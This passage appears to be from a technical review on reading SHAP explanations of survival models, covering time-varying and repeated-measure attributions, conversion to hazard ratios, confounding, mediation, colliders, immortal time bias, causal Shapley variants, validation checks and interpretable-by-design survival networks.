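Theorem 3.6 of SurvFD, by Langbein and colleagues, extends the unused-covariate problem to effects that change over time. If a covariate has no direct effect on the log-risk but depends on another covariate whose effect changes over time, its own term in the log-hazard decomposition is zero in the marginal version and non-zero in the conditional version.

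Suppose the log-risk is (1 − t/5)X₁, so the effect of the first blood test, X₁, fades to nothing over five years. With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional SHAP value of the unused test, X₂, is 0.4(1 − t/5)X₂. Its dependence plot has a slope of 0.4 at the start, 0.2 after 2.5 years and 0 after five. Plots at several times would suggest that X₂ is an early risk factor whose effect fades, even on the log-hazard scale, which otherwise avoids false time trends.

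The theorem's condition is slightly too broad. It requires only that the two covariates are dependent, but knowing the unused covariate must also change the average log-risk. For example, if X₂ were the square of X₁, the two would be strongly dependent, but knowing X₂ would not help predict the sign of X₁. The average of X₁ would be 0 at every value of X₂, so the conditional term would also be 0.

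The theorem's result for marginal SHAP also assumes that the explained function does not use the covariate. A trained network may rely partly on X₂ because it is correlated with X₁, in which case marginal SHAP will correctly attribute part of the prediction to X₂.

Repeated measurements make this problem worse, because a patient's successive values of one blood test are usually highly correlated. Networks such as Dynamic-DeepHit and DySurv predict survival from a series of visits. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, September 2026) treats each covariate in each time interval as a separate player in the Shapley formula. With marginal SHAP, a hybrid record can combine the patient's first and third visits with another patient's second, so that a stable biomarker appears to jump and then fall back.

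Their conditional version, Temporal DynSHAP, predicts the missing values in each interval from those in the interval before, using a linear model with normal errors. It always takes missing values for the first visit from the background data. Because it doesn't use known later values to fill in earlier ones, it only partly follows the conditional definition.

They tested it on 2,000 simulated patients whose data included a biomarker strongly correlated over time. The table shows the root mean squared error against a reference calculation that used the true distributions.

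| Network | Marginal (Kernel DynSHAP) | Conditional (Temporal DynSHAP) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DySurv | 0.0064 | 0.0032 | 0.0077 |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | 0.0135 | 0.0273 | 0.0265 |

The conditional version halved the error on DySurv but doubled it on Dynamic-DeepHit. On Dynamic-DeepHit, it did no better than random noise on this measure, although it beat noise on average absolute error. The researchers suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear correlations in the data, but they did not test this.

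The reference values follow the conditional approach, so the comparison favours Temporal DynSHAP. A further test favours marginal SHAP. The researchers replaced the most important groups of values with background data, which they acknowledge matches the way marginal SHAP fills in missing values, and measured how much the prediction changed. On DySurv, marginal SHAP did slightly better on both real data sets, and the two methods tied on the simulated patients. The experiments by Aas and Janzing show the same pattern, but here both kinds of test are in a single paper.

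The two versions also gave different results on a real data set of 312 patients with a chronic liver disease. For Dynamic-DeepHit, marginal SHAP assigned nearly all the attribution to the last time interval, while Temporal DynSHAP assigned more to earlier ones. Temporal DynSHAP could also give this result for a network that used only the latest value, just as the unused blood test received 0.4X₂, so the result doesn't establish that Dynamic-DeepHit uses the patient's history. Changing the early visits in a patient's record and rerunning the network would show whether it responds to them, provided the altered history is one a patient could have.

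## Can a dependence plot give a hazard ratio or a causal effect?

If a network's log-risk is additive, a dependence plot gives its hazard ratios exactly. With interactions, the plot gives numbers that differ from the hazard ratios. Whether any of these numbers is a causal effect depends on how the covariates arose and when they were recorded, which the plot doesn't show.

### From SHAP values to hazard ratios

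The log-risk is on a logarithmic scale, so exponentiating a SHAP value gives a factor that multiplies the hazard. For the patient with A = 1 and B = −1.5, the SHAP values of 0.20 and −0.75 become factors of 1.22 and 0.47. Their product, 0.58, is the ratio of this patient's hazard to that of someone with the average log-risk.

A hazard ratio for one covariate compares two of its values, x and x′. From the plot, it is

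exp(φ(x) − φ(x′))

In an additive network, the difference in SHAP value between two points on the plot equals the difference in log-risk, so exponentiating it gives the hazard ratio that the network predicts when the covariate changes from x′ to x. For example, the Cox line for age in the Dutch breast cancer study gives a hazard ratio of about 1.7 per decade.

In the running example, age interacts with the biomarker, and the biomarker's plot includes half of the interaction term. The table compares patients one standard deviation above and below the average age.

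| Biomarker | Hazard ratio from the age plot | Hazard ratio from the network |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 4.06 | 6.05 |
| B = 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| B = −1 | 1.82 | 1.22 |

The error matters most when someone compares subgroups. The network's hazard ratio for age is 5.0 times as large at B = 1 as at B = −1, but the plot makes it look only 2.2 times as large.

Individual curves avoid the problem, because the difference between a patient's log-risk at A = 1 and at A = −1 is the log of the network's hazard ratio for that patient.

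The conversion also needs marginal SHAP values on the log-risk scale. SHAP values for a survival probability are differences in probability, so exponentiating them does not give hazard ratios. Conditional SHAP gave a slope of 0.4 to the blood test that the network ignores, and that slope would convert to a hazard ratio of 1.49 per standard deviation.

### Sundrani and Lu's formula

Sundrani and Lu (2021), in *Computing the Hazard Ratios Associated with Explanatory Variables Using Machine Learning Models*, proposed a single hazard ratio per covariate, so that readers could compare a machine learning model with a Cox table. They divide the patients into two groups and calculate

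hazard ratio = (average of exp(φ) in group 1) / (average of exp(φ) in group 2)

For a yes-or-no covariate, the groups are patients with and without it. For other covariates, they are patients at or above the median and patients below it.

For a binary covariate in an additive model, the formula gives the model's hazard ratio exactly. When the model has interactions, the formula can give nearly the same value as it would without them. For age in the running example, it gives 2.28 if both covariates are normally distributed, compared with 2.24 if the network had no interaction. A reader could not tell from the 2.28 alone that the predicted hazard falls with age for one patient in ten.

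To get a confidence interval, Sundrani and Lu resampled the patients 1,000 times, trained a new XGBoost model on each sample and took the middle 95% of the hazard ratios. The interval measures how much the ratio varies between samples, but not the error from splitting interactions, which would be present in all 1,000 models.

The first test of the method used 850 simulated patients and three yes-or-no covariates with true log-risk coefficients of 1, −2 and 2. The hazard ratios from XGBoost nearly matched those from Cox regression. However, the simulation had no interactions, so it tested the formula only in the case where the formula is exact.

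They then compared the two models on three sets of cancer patients. The last column counts only covariates that were statistically significant in at least one model.

| Data | Patients | Events | Covariates | C-index, Cox | C-index, XGBoost | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 686 | 171 | 8 | 0.737 | 0.747 | 4 of 4 |
| Colon cancer | 888 | 430 | 10 | 0.647 | 0.663 | 6 of 6 |
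| Twelve cancer types | 2,912 | 984 | 143 | 0.757 | 0.774 | 25 of 29 |

In the largest data set, the models gave the same direction for 104 of the 143 covariates (73%), compared with about half expected by chance. Most of these covariates were gene mutations, many of which probably have effects close to zero. Of the 29 significant covariates, only 11 matched in both direction and significance.

### Why Kaplan–Meier curves don't settle a disagreement

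Two of the disagreements were over lung adenocarcinoma and lung squamous cell carcinoma, for which XGBoost and Cox regression gave hazard ratios on opposite sides of 1. Sundrani and Lu drew Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of a group still alive at each time, and concluded that XGBoost was right because survival dropped quickly in both lung cancer groups.

But Kaplan–Meier curves compare the groups without adjusting for covariates, while a Cox hazard ratio compares patients with the same values of the other covariates. Suppose that advanced stage multiplies the hazard by 5, that lung cancer multiplies it by 0.8 at any given stage, and that 80% of lung cancer patients but only 20% of the others have an advanced stage. At the start of follow-up, the lung cancer group would then have 1.9 times the death rate of the others, so its Kaplan–Meier curve would drop faster even though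 the adjusted hazard ratio of 0.8 is correct.

The reference group could also differ. The pan-cancer data had a separate yes-or-no column for every cancer type. A Cox model can't estimate a coefficient for all of them because the last column follows from the others, so software usually drops one. The remaining hazard ratios compare each type with the dropped one. If the dropped type were deadlier than lung cancer, lung cancer would have a hazard ratio below 1 even if it were deadlier than most other types. Kaplan–Meier curves showing worse survival for lung cancer than for all other patients combined wouldn't contradict this ratio, because they use a different reference group.

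The curves could have supported XGBoost if Sundrani and Lu had compared lung cancer patients with other patients of the same age and stage. A more direct test would have been to check both models' predictions for lung cancer patients outside the training data.

Sundrani and Lu demonstrated the formula only on XGBoost and left neural networks to later work. Some later studies report SHAP values and hazard ratios side by side instead of converting one into the other. *Leveraging machine learning with real-world data for hypothesis generation* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease among farmers, explains an XGBoost survival model with SHAP and warns that the values are neither causal effects nor epidemiological effect sizes. Its hazard ratios come from a separate Cox model for each covariate, adjusted for age and sex. The two analyses adjust for different variables, so their results can disagree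 without either being wrong.

*Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* (2026) is also careful with competing causes of death. Its XGBoost model treats deaths from other causes as censoring, but its Fine–Gray regression, a standard method for competing risks, does not. The researchers describe the SHAP analysis as a second view of the question, not a substitute for the regression.

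Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a neural network, Delphi-2M, on the health records of 402,799 people to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. They describe its SHAP values as similar to hazard ratios. For one person, earlier digestive diseases raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold, and the cancer diagnosis then raised predicted mortality almost ten thousandfold. They caution against reading such dependencies as causal.

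### Confounding

A confounder influences both the covariate of interest and the outcome. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer care, where targeted drugs often improve survival but doctors are more likely to prescribe them to patients with advanced disease. Suppose a drug halves the death rate at every stage, and 80% of treated patients but 20% of untreated patients have late-stage disease.

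| Deaths per person-year | Early stage | Late stage | Whole group at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Untreated | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

A network trained without stage as an input will learn that treated patients die faster, with a hazard ratio of about 1.2. Its predictions are right on average, and the SHAP values explain them accurately, but the plot makes a beneficial drug look harmful. With stage as an input, the network can learn the true hazard ratio of 0.5.

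A similar error occurs with "what-if" explanations. With one method for survival models, an explanation might be that taking three tablets instead of one would have delayed the disease's return. Langbein and colleagues call the validity of this causal conclusion "highly questionable". Patients who took three tablets may have differed in other ways from those who took one.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, published by the SHAP project, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost on eight features to predict who would renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true causal effect of each feature and could draw it on that feature's dependence plot.

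| Feature | SHAP plot | True effect on renewal | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Rises | Rises | Unrelated to the other features |
| Bugs reported | Rises | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Falls | Rises slightly | Sales staff offer discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spending | Rises | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades |
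| Sales calls | Rises too little | Rises | Part of the effect goes to another feature |

The model had no data on how much a customer needed the product, so it could not adjust for it. Advertising is a more worrying case because the model did have both confounders, usage and upgrade dates. XGBoost tends to fit simple models, so it relied on advertising spending, which summarised both confounders in one feature. A survival network with a penalty on its weights could likewise rely on a treatment that closely tracks disease stage instead of on stage itself, so including a confounder as an input doesn't guarantee that the network adjusts for it.

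Dillon and colleagues then applied double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects. One model predicts advertising spending from the confounders, a second predicts renewal from them, and a third tests whether the first two models' errors are correlated. They found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). For discounts, they estimated a large negative effect, which is wrong because the confounder was still missing. Renewal was a yes-or-no outcome, so a survival version would also have to handle censoring.

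The economy plot was right because the economy was independent of the other features, both recorded and hidden. Such independence is rare in patient records, but a randomised trial creates it for the treatment. If a network is trained on trial data, the case for reading the treatment's plot as causal is therefore much stronger than it is for the plots of age or blood values.

### Mediation

A mediator is a variable through which a covariate acts on the outcome. Suppose smoking raises the log-risk by 0.3 directly and lowers lung function by one standard deviation, which raises the log-risk by another 0.5. Smoking therefore raises any one patient's log-risk by 0.8 in total, a hazard ratio of 2.2. A network with both inputs can learn these effects exactly, and its smoking plot will then show a gap of 0.3 between smokers and nonsmokers, a hazard ratio of 1.35. The other 0.5 appears in the plot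 for lung function.

The smaller number is right for comparing a smoker and a non-smoker with the same lung function, but it leaves out most of the harm for someone deciding whether to start smoking.

The sales calls in the customer simulation follow the same pattern. In the formula that Dillon and colleagues published with their code, a call adds 0.005 to a customer's score directly, 0.015 by adding an interaction with the company, and 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product, so the direct part is about an eighth of the total. When they trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came much closer to the true effect.

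Removing the other inputs works only if none of them is a confounder, and data sets don't come with confounders labeled. Dillon and colleagues consider it safer to keep a variable in the model when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder can make an effect appear where none exists.

### Colliders and suppressors

Keeping a variable in the model can also create an effect that doesn't exist. This happens with a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Take a blood marker that is the sum of hidden disease severity and the size of the patient's last meal. Severity is the log-risk, and the meal has no effect on survival. A network that receives the marker and the meal can recover the severity exactly:

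log-risk = marker − meal

The formula gives the best possible prediction and is additive, so the dependence plots match it exactly. The plot for the meal falls with a slope of −1, which is a hazard ratio of 0.37 per unit. The network uses the meal only to remove the meal's contribution from the marker, and statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. A reader who read the slope as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that large meals protect patients.

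Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, work through a medical version. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate. Their numbers give these probabilities for a patient with a glucose reading of 130:

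| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 20 g | 99% |
| 60 g | 21% |
| 100 g | Below 0.1% |

A big breakfast can explain a high blood sugar reading, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation. SHAP values for breakfast therefore fall as carbohydrate rises, although one breakfast neither causes nor prevents diabetes. In a second simulation with body mass index and two blood sugar measurements, a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes for the same reason.

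Patient selection can have the same effect. A study of infants who weigh less than 1,500 g at birth includes some who were born very early and others who grew slowly in the womb. At a given low weight, those who grew slowly tend to be more mature. Slow growth could therefore look protective even if it is harmful.

### Covariates recorded after follow-up begins

Bozhbanbayeva, Abilbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *A deep-learning approach to predict mortality in very-low-birth-weight infants*, trained DeepSurv on the records of 958 such infants in Kazakhstan, 244 of whom died. Follow-up started at birth, but four of the eleven covariates were diagnoses that doctors could have made at admission or later in the stay: a breathing disorder, bleeding in the brain, a bowel disease and a clotting failure called DIC. The network used all four as if they were known from birth.

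This can distort a plot in two directions. First, it can make a diagnosis look protective, because an infant has to live long enough to receive it. Suppose 1,000 infants have a constant death rate of 2% a day, and on day 10 half of the survivors receive a diagnosis that has no effect on survival. All 181 infants who died before day 10 are in the undiagnosed group.

| By day 28 | Diagnosed | Not diagnosed |
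|---|---|---|
| Infants | 409 | 591 |
| Deaths | 124 | 305 |
| Deaths per 100 infant-days | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The ratio of the death rates is 0.44, so a harmless diagnosis appears to cut mortality by more than half, an error epidemiologists call immortal time bias.

The second distortion makes a diagnosis look more harmful than it was at birth. A clotting failure that develops in the last hours of life marks infants who are already dying. Disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC) had a high contribution in the SHAP analysis, but Bozhbanbayeva and colleagues say readers should take this as an association between developing DIC and death, not as the strength of a predictor at birth.

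Immortal time could also explain part of the network's poor calibration in the first week. Among infants with a predicted risk of about 5% by day 7, about 28% died. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the instability of newborns at that age. But an infant who died on day 3 had little time to receive any later diagnosis, so the network would have received "no" for all four diagnoses.

The team also built a web tool for use at admission, and it asks users to re-enter the diagnoses as they change. A "no" at admission means that doctors haven't made the diagnosis yet, whereas in the training data it meant that they never made it during the recorded stay. The tool may therefore underestimate the risk of infants who are about to develop a complication.

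A landmark analysis avoids the problem. *Explainable Survival Modeling in Pediatric Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* (2026) uses only covariates known before the transplant in its first model, which covers 839 children. A second model starts on day 100, includes only the 721 children still under follow-up, and adds the complications that doctors had diagnosed by then. Only 121 of the 236 deaths happened after day 100, so the second model has less data to fit. A dependence plot from the second model applies only to children who reached that day.

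### What a correct hazard ratio leaves unsettled

A hazard ratio is harder to interpret than it looks, even without confounders, mediators, colliders or late covariates. In a hypothetical randomised trial, a drug halves every patient's hazard. Without the drug, the hazard is 1.0 per year for the half of patients who are frail and 0.1 for the rest, who are robust. Nobody recorded who was frail.

| Time | Hazard, untreated | Hazard, treated | Hazard ratio | Frail among survivors: untreated, treated |
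|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 50%, 50% |
| 1 year | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 29%, 39% |
| 3 years | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 6%, 21% |

The hazard ratio moves towards 1 even though the drug's effect on each patient never changes. Frail patients die sooner without the drug, so the untreated survivors become healthier than the treated ones. Randomisation made the groups comparable only at the start.

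A DeepSurv network without frailty as an input would learn a single hazard ratio somewhere between 0.50 and 0.91. Adding frailty would bring it to 0.50, even though frailty was not a confounder. The hazard ratio depends on which other covariates are in the model, even when they are unrelated to the treatment, a property called non-collapsibility. Two studies with different inputs can therefore report different hazard ratios for the same drug and both be correct.

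A network whose hazard ratios can change over time, such as Cox-Time, would probably fit a treatment effect that fades over time. The treatment's plots on the log-hazard scale would flatten from year to year, and a reader might suggest stopping the drug after three years. Stopping would harm patients, since the drug still halves each one's hazard.

Survival probabilities are easier to interpret in a trial, because they count everyone who started. After three years, 54% of the treated and 40% of the untreated patients are alive. The difference, about 15 percentage points before rounding, is the drug's causal effect on three-year survival in this population.

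Selection can also happen before follow-up starts. The UK Biobank recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70, and its records contain no deaths before recruitment. Shmatko and colleagues point out that mortality in the data therefore jumps from zero at recruitment, and a model can wrongly attribute the jump to unrelated variables recorded at the same visit. Delphi-2M's predictions also reflected how the records were compiled. Hospitals diagnose 93% of septicaemia cases, and the model's predicted rate of septicaemia was 8 times higher for people with any other hospital record.

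### Causal Shapley methods

Several methods build causal knowledge into the Shapley formula. Most need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. According to *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), causal Shapley values need the complete graph, while the asymmetric Shapley values described earlier need only part of it. Shapley Flow assigns shares to the arrows instead of the covariates.

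In causal Shapley values, v(S) is the average prediction after setting the covariates in S to the patient's values and letting the remaining covariates respond according to the graph. In the smoking example, setting smoking first also lowers lung function, so smoking contributes its total effect of 0.8. If lung function is already fixed, smoking contributes only 0.3. The Shapley formula averages these two contributions.

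| Method | Gap in the smoking plot | Hazard ratio from the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.30 (direct effect) | 1.35 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| Asymmetric, smoking first | 0.80 (total effect) | 2.23 |

The causal Shapley value divides the prediction fairly among the features under a causal rule. Even with a correct graph and a perfect network, it is not the direct or total effect of an intervention. The asymmetric version gives the total effect in this example because smoking has no causes and comes first in every ordering of the features.

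cc-Shapley targets colliders. Martin and Haufe measure how much a covariate says about the outcome after someone has set the other covariates, instead of merely observing them. Setting a patient's glucose by force breaks its link with breakfast, so breakfast gets a value of zero. By their analysis, causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative share because they explain a model that uses it. Another variant, do-Shapley, gives every covariate zero in this example, because diabetes causes the glucose reading and not the reverse.

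A covariate can still have a nonzero cc-Shapley value without having any effect. Glucose gets a large one, although changing a glucose reading would not cure diabetes. If the first of the two blood tests in the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.8, causes the second and alone determines the outcome, the second gets 0.4X₂, the same as with conditional SHAP, and the first gets X₁. These values no longer add up to the prediction, so cc-Shapley also lacks local accuracy. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the method requires a known graph without hidden confounders, and two fitted models per covariate for every set of other covariates.

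Ng and colleagues try to avoid needing an expert's graph by learning one from the data. Their method finds the arrows with tests of statistical independence and estimates the strength of each one with regressions. It then multiplies each covariate's Shapley value by the covariate's share of the total causal strength and rescales the results so they add up to the prediction.

The rescaling can reverse the signs of SHAP values. Suppose the log-risk is 0.4X₁ + 0.6X₂ and the two covariates are independent. A patient with X₁ = 2.5 and X₂ = −1.5 has SHAP values of 1.0 and −0.9, which sum to 0.1. Multiplying them by the causal shares of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.40 and −0.54, which sum to −0.14. To bring the total back to 0.1, the method multiplies both by about −0.7, giving −0.29 and 0.39. The covariate that raises this patient's predicted risk now appears to lower it. The method also gives zero to any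 covariate without a causal path to the outcome, even if the network relies on that covariate, which could hide the network's dependence on a proxy.

ConfoundingSHAP compares the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients with the difference after full adjustment, and splits the gap among the covariates. In the drug example, stage would receive the whole gap. Ordinary SHAP values for an outcome model can't show how much each covariate contributes to confounding because they mainly identify covariates associated with a good or bad prognosis, as Brockschmidt and colleagues point out. Their method assumes that the recorded covariates include every confounder. In the customer simulation, it could not have found the customers' need for the product, which nobody had measured.

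## How can a reading be checked before it is reported?

Analysts would have caught many of the misreadings in the published studies if they had retrained the network or run it on a few altered records. The table lists five checks in the order an analyst would normally use them.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and calibration on held-out patients | A network that predicts poorly or has memorised its training patients | Good networks that rely on the wrong covariates |
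| Refits with new seeds and bootstrap samples | Shapes that depend on chance | Errors that every refit shares, such as confounding |
| Grouping correlated covariates | Credit that moves between similar covariates | Which covariate in the group matters |
| Accumulated local effects | Patterns that come from impossible patients | Opposite effects in subgroups that cancel out |
| Simulated outcomes | Errors anywhere in the procedure, from training to plotting | Whatever the simulation leaves out, such as a hidden confounder |

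### Performance on held-out patients

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) write in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* that "an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model." They advise testing the model on patients it has not seen, and explaining a complex model only if it predicts clearly better than a simple one. If an ordinary Cox model predicts as well as the network, the analyst can report the Cox coefficients instead of the plots.

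The C-index measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a good C-index doesn't show that the vertical scale of a plot is right. The analyst can test the scale by fitting a Cox model to the held-out patients with the network's log-risk as its only covariate. A coefficient near 1 means the log-risks have about the right spread. A coefficient of 0.5 means they are spread twice as widely as they should be, so a true hazard ratio of 2 would look like 4 on the plot. For predicted probabilities, the analyst can group patients by predicted five-year risk and compare each group's average with its Kaplan–Meier estimate. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* likewise puts SHAP after calibration and an analysis of whether the model would improve decisions.

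### Refitting the network

A plot from one trained network doesn't show how much of its shape is due to chance. Refitting does:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which is a random draw of training patients with replacement, as large as the original training set.
2. Train a new network on it from new random starting weights.
3. Compute SHAP values for the same held-out patients with the same background data.
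4. Draw a smooth line through the new dependence plot and lay it over the lines from the other networks.

A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, some more than once. In a study with 63 deaths, like the one on lung transplantation, each network would learn from about 40 different deaths, so the lines may scatter more than with full samples. Copies of the same patient must also stay together when the data are split into training and validation sets, or the network will look better than it is.

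Neural networks may need this check more than tree models do. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air. They repeated the training 20 times on different splits of the data and compared the five covariates with the highest SHAP importance. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of covariates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree models but 0.38 for a baseline neural network, or slightly fewer than three shared covariates out of five. The lists also differed between models, with an average similarity of 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other.

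Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the effect of retraining from the effect of rerunning SHAP on the same model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on data sets of 392 and 988 records, while rerunning SHAP caused more on two sets of about 45,000. For a neural network on one of the large sets, changing the sample of 100 background records between runs changed the top covariates in 43% of comparisons. Many survival studies are closer in size to the small sets, so an analyst who only reruns SHAP would miss much of the instability.

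Replacing the background with cluster averages made the results much more repeatable, but repeatable results can still be wrong. On one large data set, the three most important covariates often differed from those obtained with the full background.

Rankings can also exaggerate the problem, because two covariates with nearly equal importance can swap places while their curves hardly change. The overlaid curves are therefore better evidence for reading a dependence plot. If they all rise after 70 but only some dip at 50, the analyst should report only the rise.

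### Grouping correlated covariates

Some of the disagreement between refits comes from correlated covariates. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important covariates in one model of an ensemble trained on Framingham heart study data, but ranked near the bottom in other models.

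Adding up the SHAP values within a group often removes this instability. In the earlier example of two near-duplicate blood tests, two networks with almost the same predictions had very different plots for each test. In each network, the two SHAP values add up to the whole log-risk, so their sum hardly differs between the networks. The analyst can plot this sum against the average of the two tests.

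A group's measured importance depends on whether its SHAP values are added before or after taking absolute values. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) adds the signed values within each patient, then takes absolute values and averages them across patients. If a patient has +0.5 for one test and −0.4 for the other, the group moved the prediction by 0.1. Taking absolute values first would give 0.9.

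The sum of the SHAP values in a group can differ from the SHAP value of the group treated as a single player in the Shapley formula. If a three-way interaction term involves two covariates in the group and one outside it, the sum includes two thirds of the term, while the single-player value includes half. A paper should state which method it used.

*Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (Yang and Liu, 2026) recommends grouping correlated covariates, for example by genetic pathway, and reporting bootstrap intervals for SHAP values. Keeping only one covariate from each group is simpler, but that covariate then stands in for the others, and one of the dropped covariates may have been a confounder. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out dependence, so Molnar and colleagues recommend also using at least one measure that can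 detect curved relationships.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that Apley and Zhu proposed in 2016, show how the prediction responds to a covariate without moving patients far from their real values. For age, the steps are:

1. Divide the age range into intervals with equal numbers of patients.
2. For each patient in an interval, run the network at the lower and upper ends of the interval, keeping the patient's other covariates, and take the difference.
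3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the youngest interval to the oldest, and shift the curve so that it averages zero.

A 62-year-old might have predictions at 60 and 65, but never at 30. This takes only two network runs per patient.

ALE settles some of the earlier ambiguities. Rozenfeld's formula and decision tree made the same predictions for every possible patient but had different marginal SHAP values. Their ALE curves for X₁ are identical if one interval ends at zero, because ALE then moves no patient into the impossible region. Both curves have a slope of 1 below zero and 2 above it. ALE also gives a flat line to a blood test that the network ignores, while conditional SHAP gives it a slope.

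The ALE curve needs careful reading when covariates interact. Suppose that age and the biomarker in the running example have a correlation of 0.8. Patients of age A then have an average biomarker of 0.8A, so the slope of the curve is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8A, or 0.5 + 0.32A. The curve rises by 1.64 between A = 0 and A = 2, but the network's log-risk would rise by only 1.0 for a patient whose biomarker stays at the overall average. The difference arises because the steep part of the curve comes from older patients, whose biomarkers are high. Molnar and colleagues therefore warn that an ALE curve can be interpreted only interval by interval.

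Opposite effects in two subgroups can cancel out in an ALE curve, as they do in partial dependence. Individual curves show when this happens, and the bounds that Günther and colleagues add to SHAP plots can also help detect it. Yes-or-no covariates are another weak point because they have no nearby values. Step 2 therefore has to switch a patient from 0 to 1, which can again create an impossible record.

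### Simulated outcomes

A simulation can test the whole procedure on a problem with a known answer. Keeping the real table of covariates preserves every correlation, so the analyst only has to invent a log-risk g and generate event times from it. With a constant baseline hazard λ and a random number U between 0 and 1, an event time is

T = −ln(U) / (λ exp(g))

With λ = 0.1 per year and U = 0.5, a patient with g = 0 has the event after 6.9 years, and a patient with g = 0.69 after about 3.5. The analyst then censors these times in roughly the pattern of the real study, trains the same kind of network and draws the same plots. The formula should give no effect to at least one covariate that is correlated with an influential one. If the plots for the covariate with no effect have slopes of up to 0.2 across repeated simulations, a slope of 0.2 in the real study is weak evidence of an effect.

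*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of test on 5,000 simulated loan applicants. A linear formula determined approval, and a neural network classified 86% of held-out cases correctly. SHAP values matched the sign of the covariate's true effect no more often than random numbers did. The test was partly unfair, because in a linear model a covariate's SHAP value has the opposite sign to its coefficient for everyone below the covariate's mean.

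Dividing each SHAP value by the covariate's distance from its mean, which is closer to reading the slope of a dependence plot, raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from about 0 to 0.6. Agreement with the true effects improved as the network became more accurate, but it was still incomplete when the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.99. Agreement was also worse when covariates depended on each other. When marriage made a cosigner more likely, SHAP almost never gave marriage the right sign. Part of this disagreement arises because the researchers' definition of a true effect includes effects through other covariates.

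Averaging explanations over several accurate models also improved the match. In a plot, showing every model's curve is safer than showing only the average. If half the networks use one blood test and half use a near-duplicate, the average shows a moderate slope for both tests, a pattern that no single network has.

### Survival networks that are interpretable by design

Another option is to train an additive survival network, which has a small subnetwork for each covariate and adds up their outputs. Plotting a subnetwork's output shows exactly how its covariate contributes to the network's output, so no SHAP estimator is needed. CoxNAM uses this structure for the log-risk of a Cox model.

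DyS (Van Ness and Udell, 2024, *Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis*) adds subnetworks for pairs of covariates and has a separate output for each time. It drops covariates that contribute little, and it fits the single-covariate curves first, then freezes them while it learns the pairs. On four benchmark data sets, it matched or beat DeepSurv on time-dependent AUC, a ranking measure averaged over follow-up. The largest gap was on breast cancer data, where DyS scored 0.760 and DeepSurv 0.698. In a heart failure study of about 670,000 patients, DyS scored 0.826 with 45 to 65 covariates, while DeepHit scored 0.829 with all 2,410.

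DyS plots still need care because the model turns its summed outputs into event probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between the outputs for different times. Adding the same curve for body temperature to the output at every time would change the slope of every temperature plot without changing any prediction. So the slope at one time is not meaningful alone. Van Ness and Udell found that the slope for body temperature was positive at one year and negative at three, and suggested that high and low temperatures might signal different kinds of risk. But a covariate that raised the hazard at all times could produce the same pattern, as it could with DeepHit's interval probabilities.

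CoxSE, by Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024), in *CoxSE*, is a self-explaining network. It writes the log-risk as a sum of weights times covariates, where each weight can depend on all the covariates:

g(x) = w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + …

Because of this, it can represent interactions. A penalty pushes each weight towards the network's slope for that covariate. The table gives the C-index as a percentage. The first three data sets are simulations with 50,000 patients each.

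| Data | Linear Cox | DeepSurv | CoxNAM (additive) | CoxSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear log-risk | 67.67 | 67.68 | 67.67 | 67.68 |
| Squared terms | 50.07 | 75.30 | 75.30 | 75.29 |
| Squared terms and an interaction | 50.01 | 77.92 | 70.84 | 77.93 |
| FLCHAIN (7,874 people, blood proteins) | 78.33 | 78.45 | 78.59 | 78.57 |
| SEER (458,117 cancer patients) | 80.05 | 84.35 | 83.86 | 84.37 |

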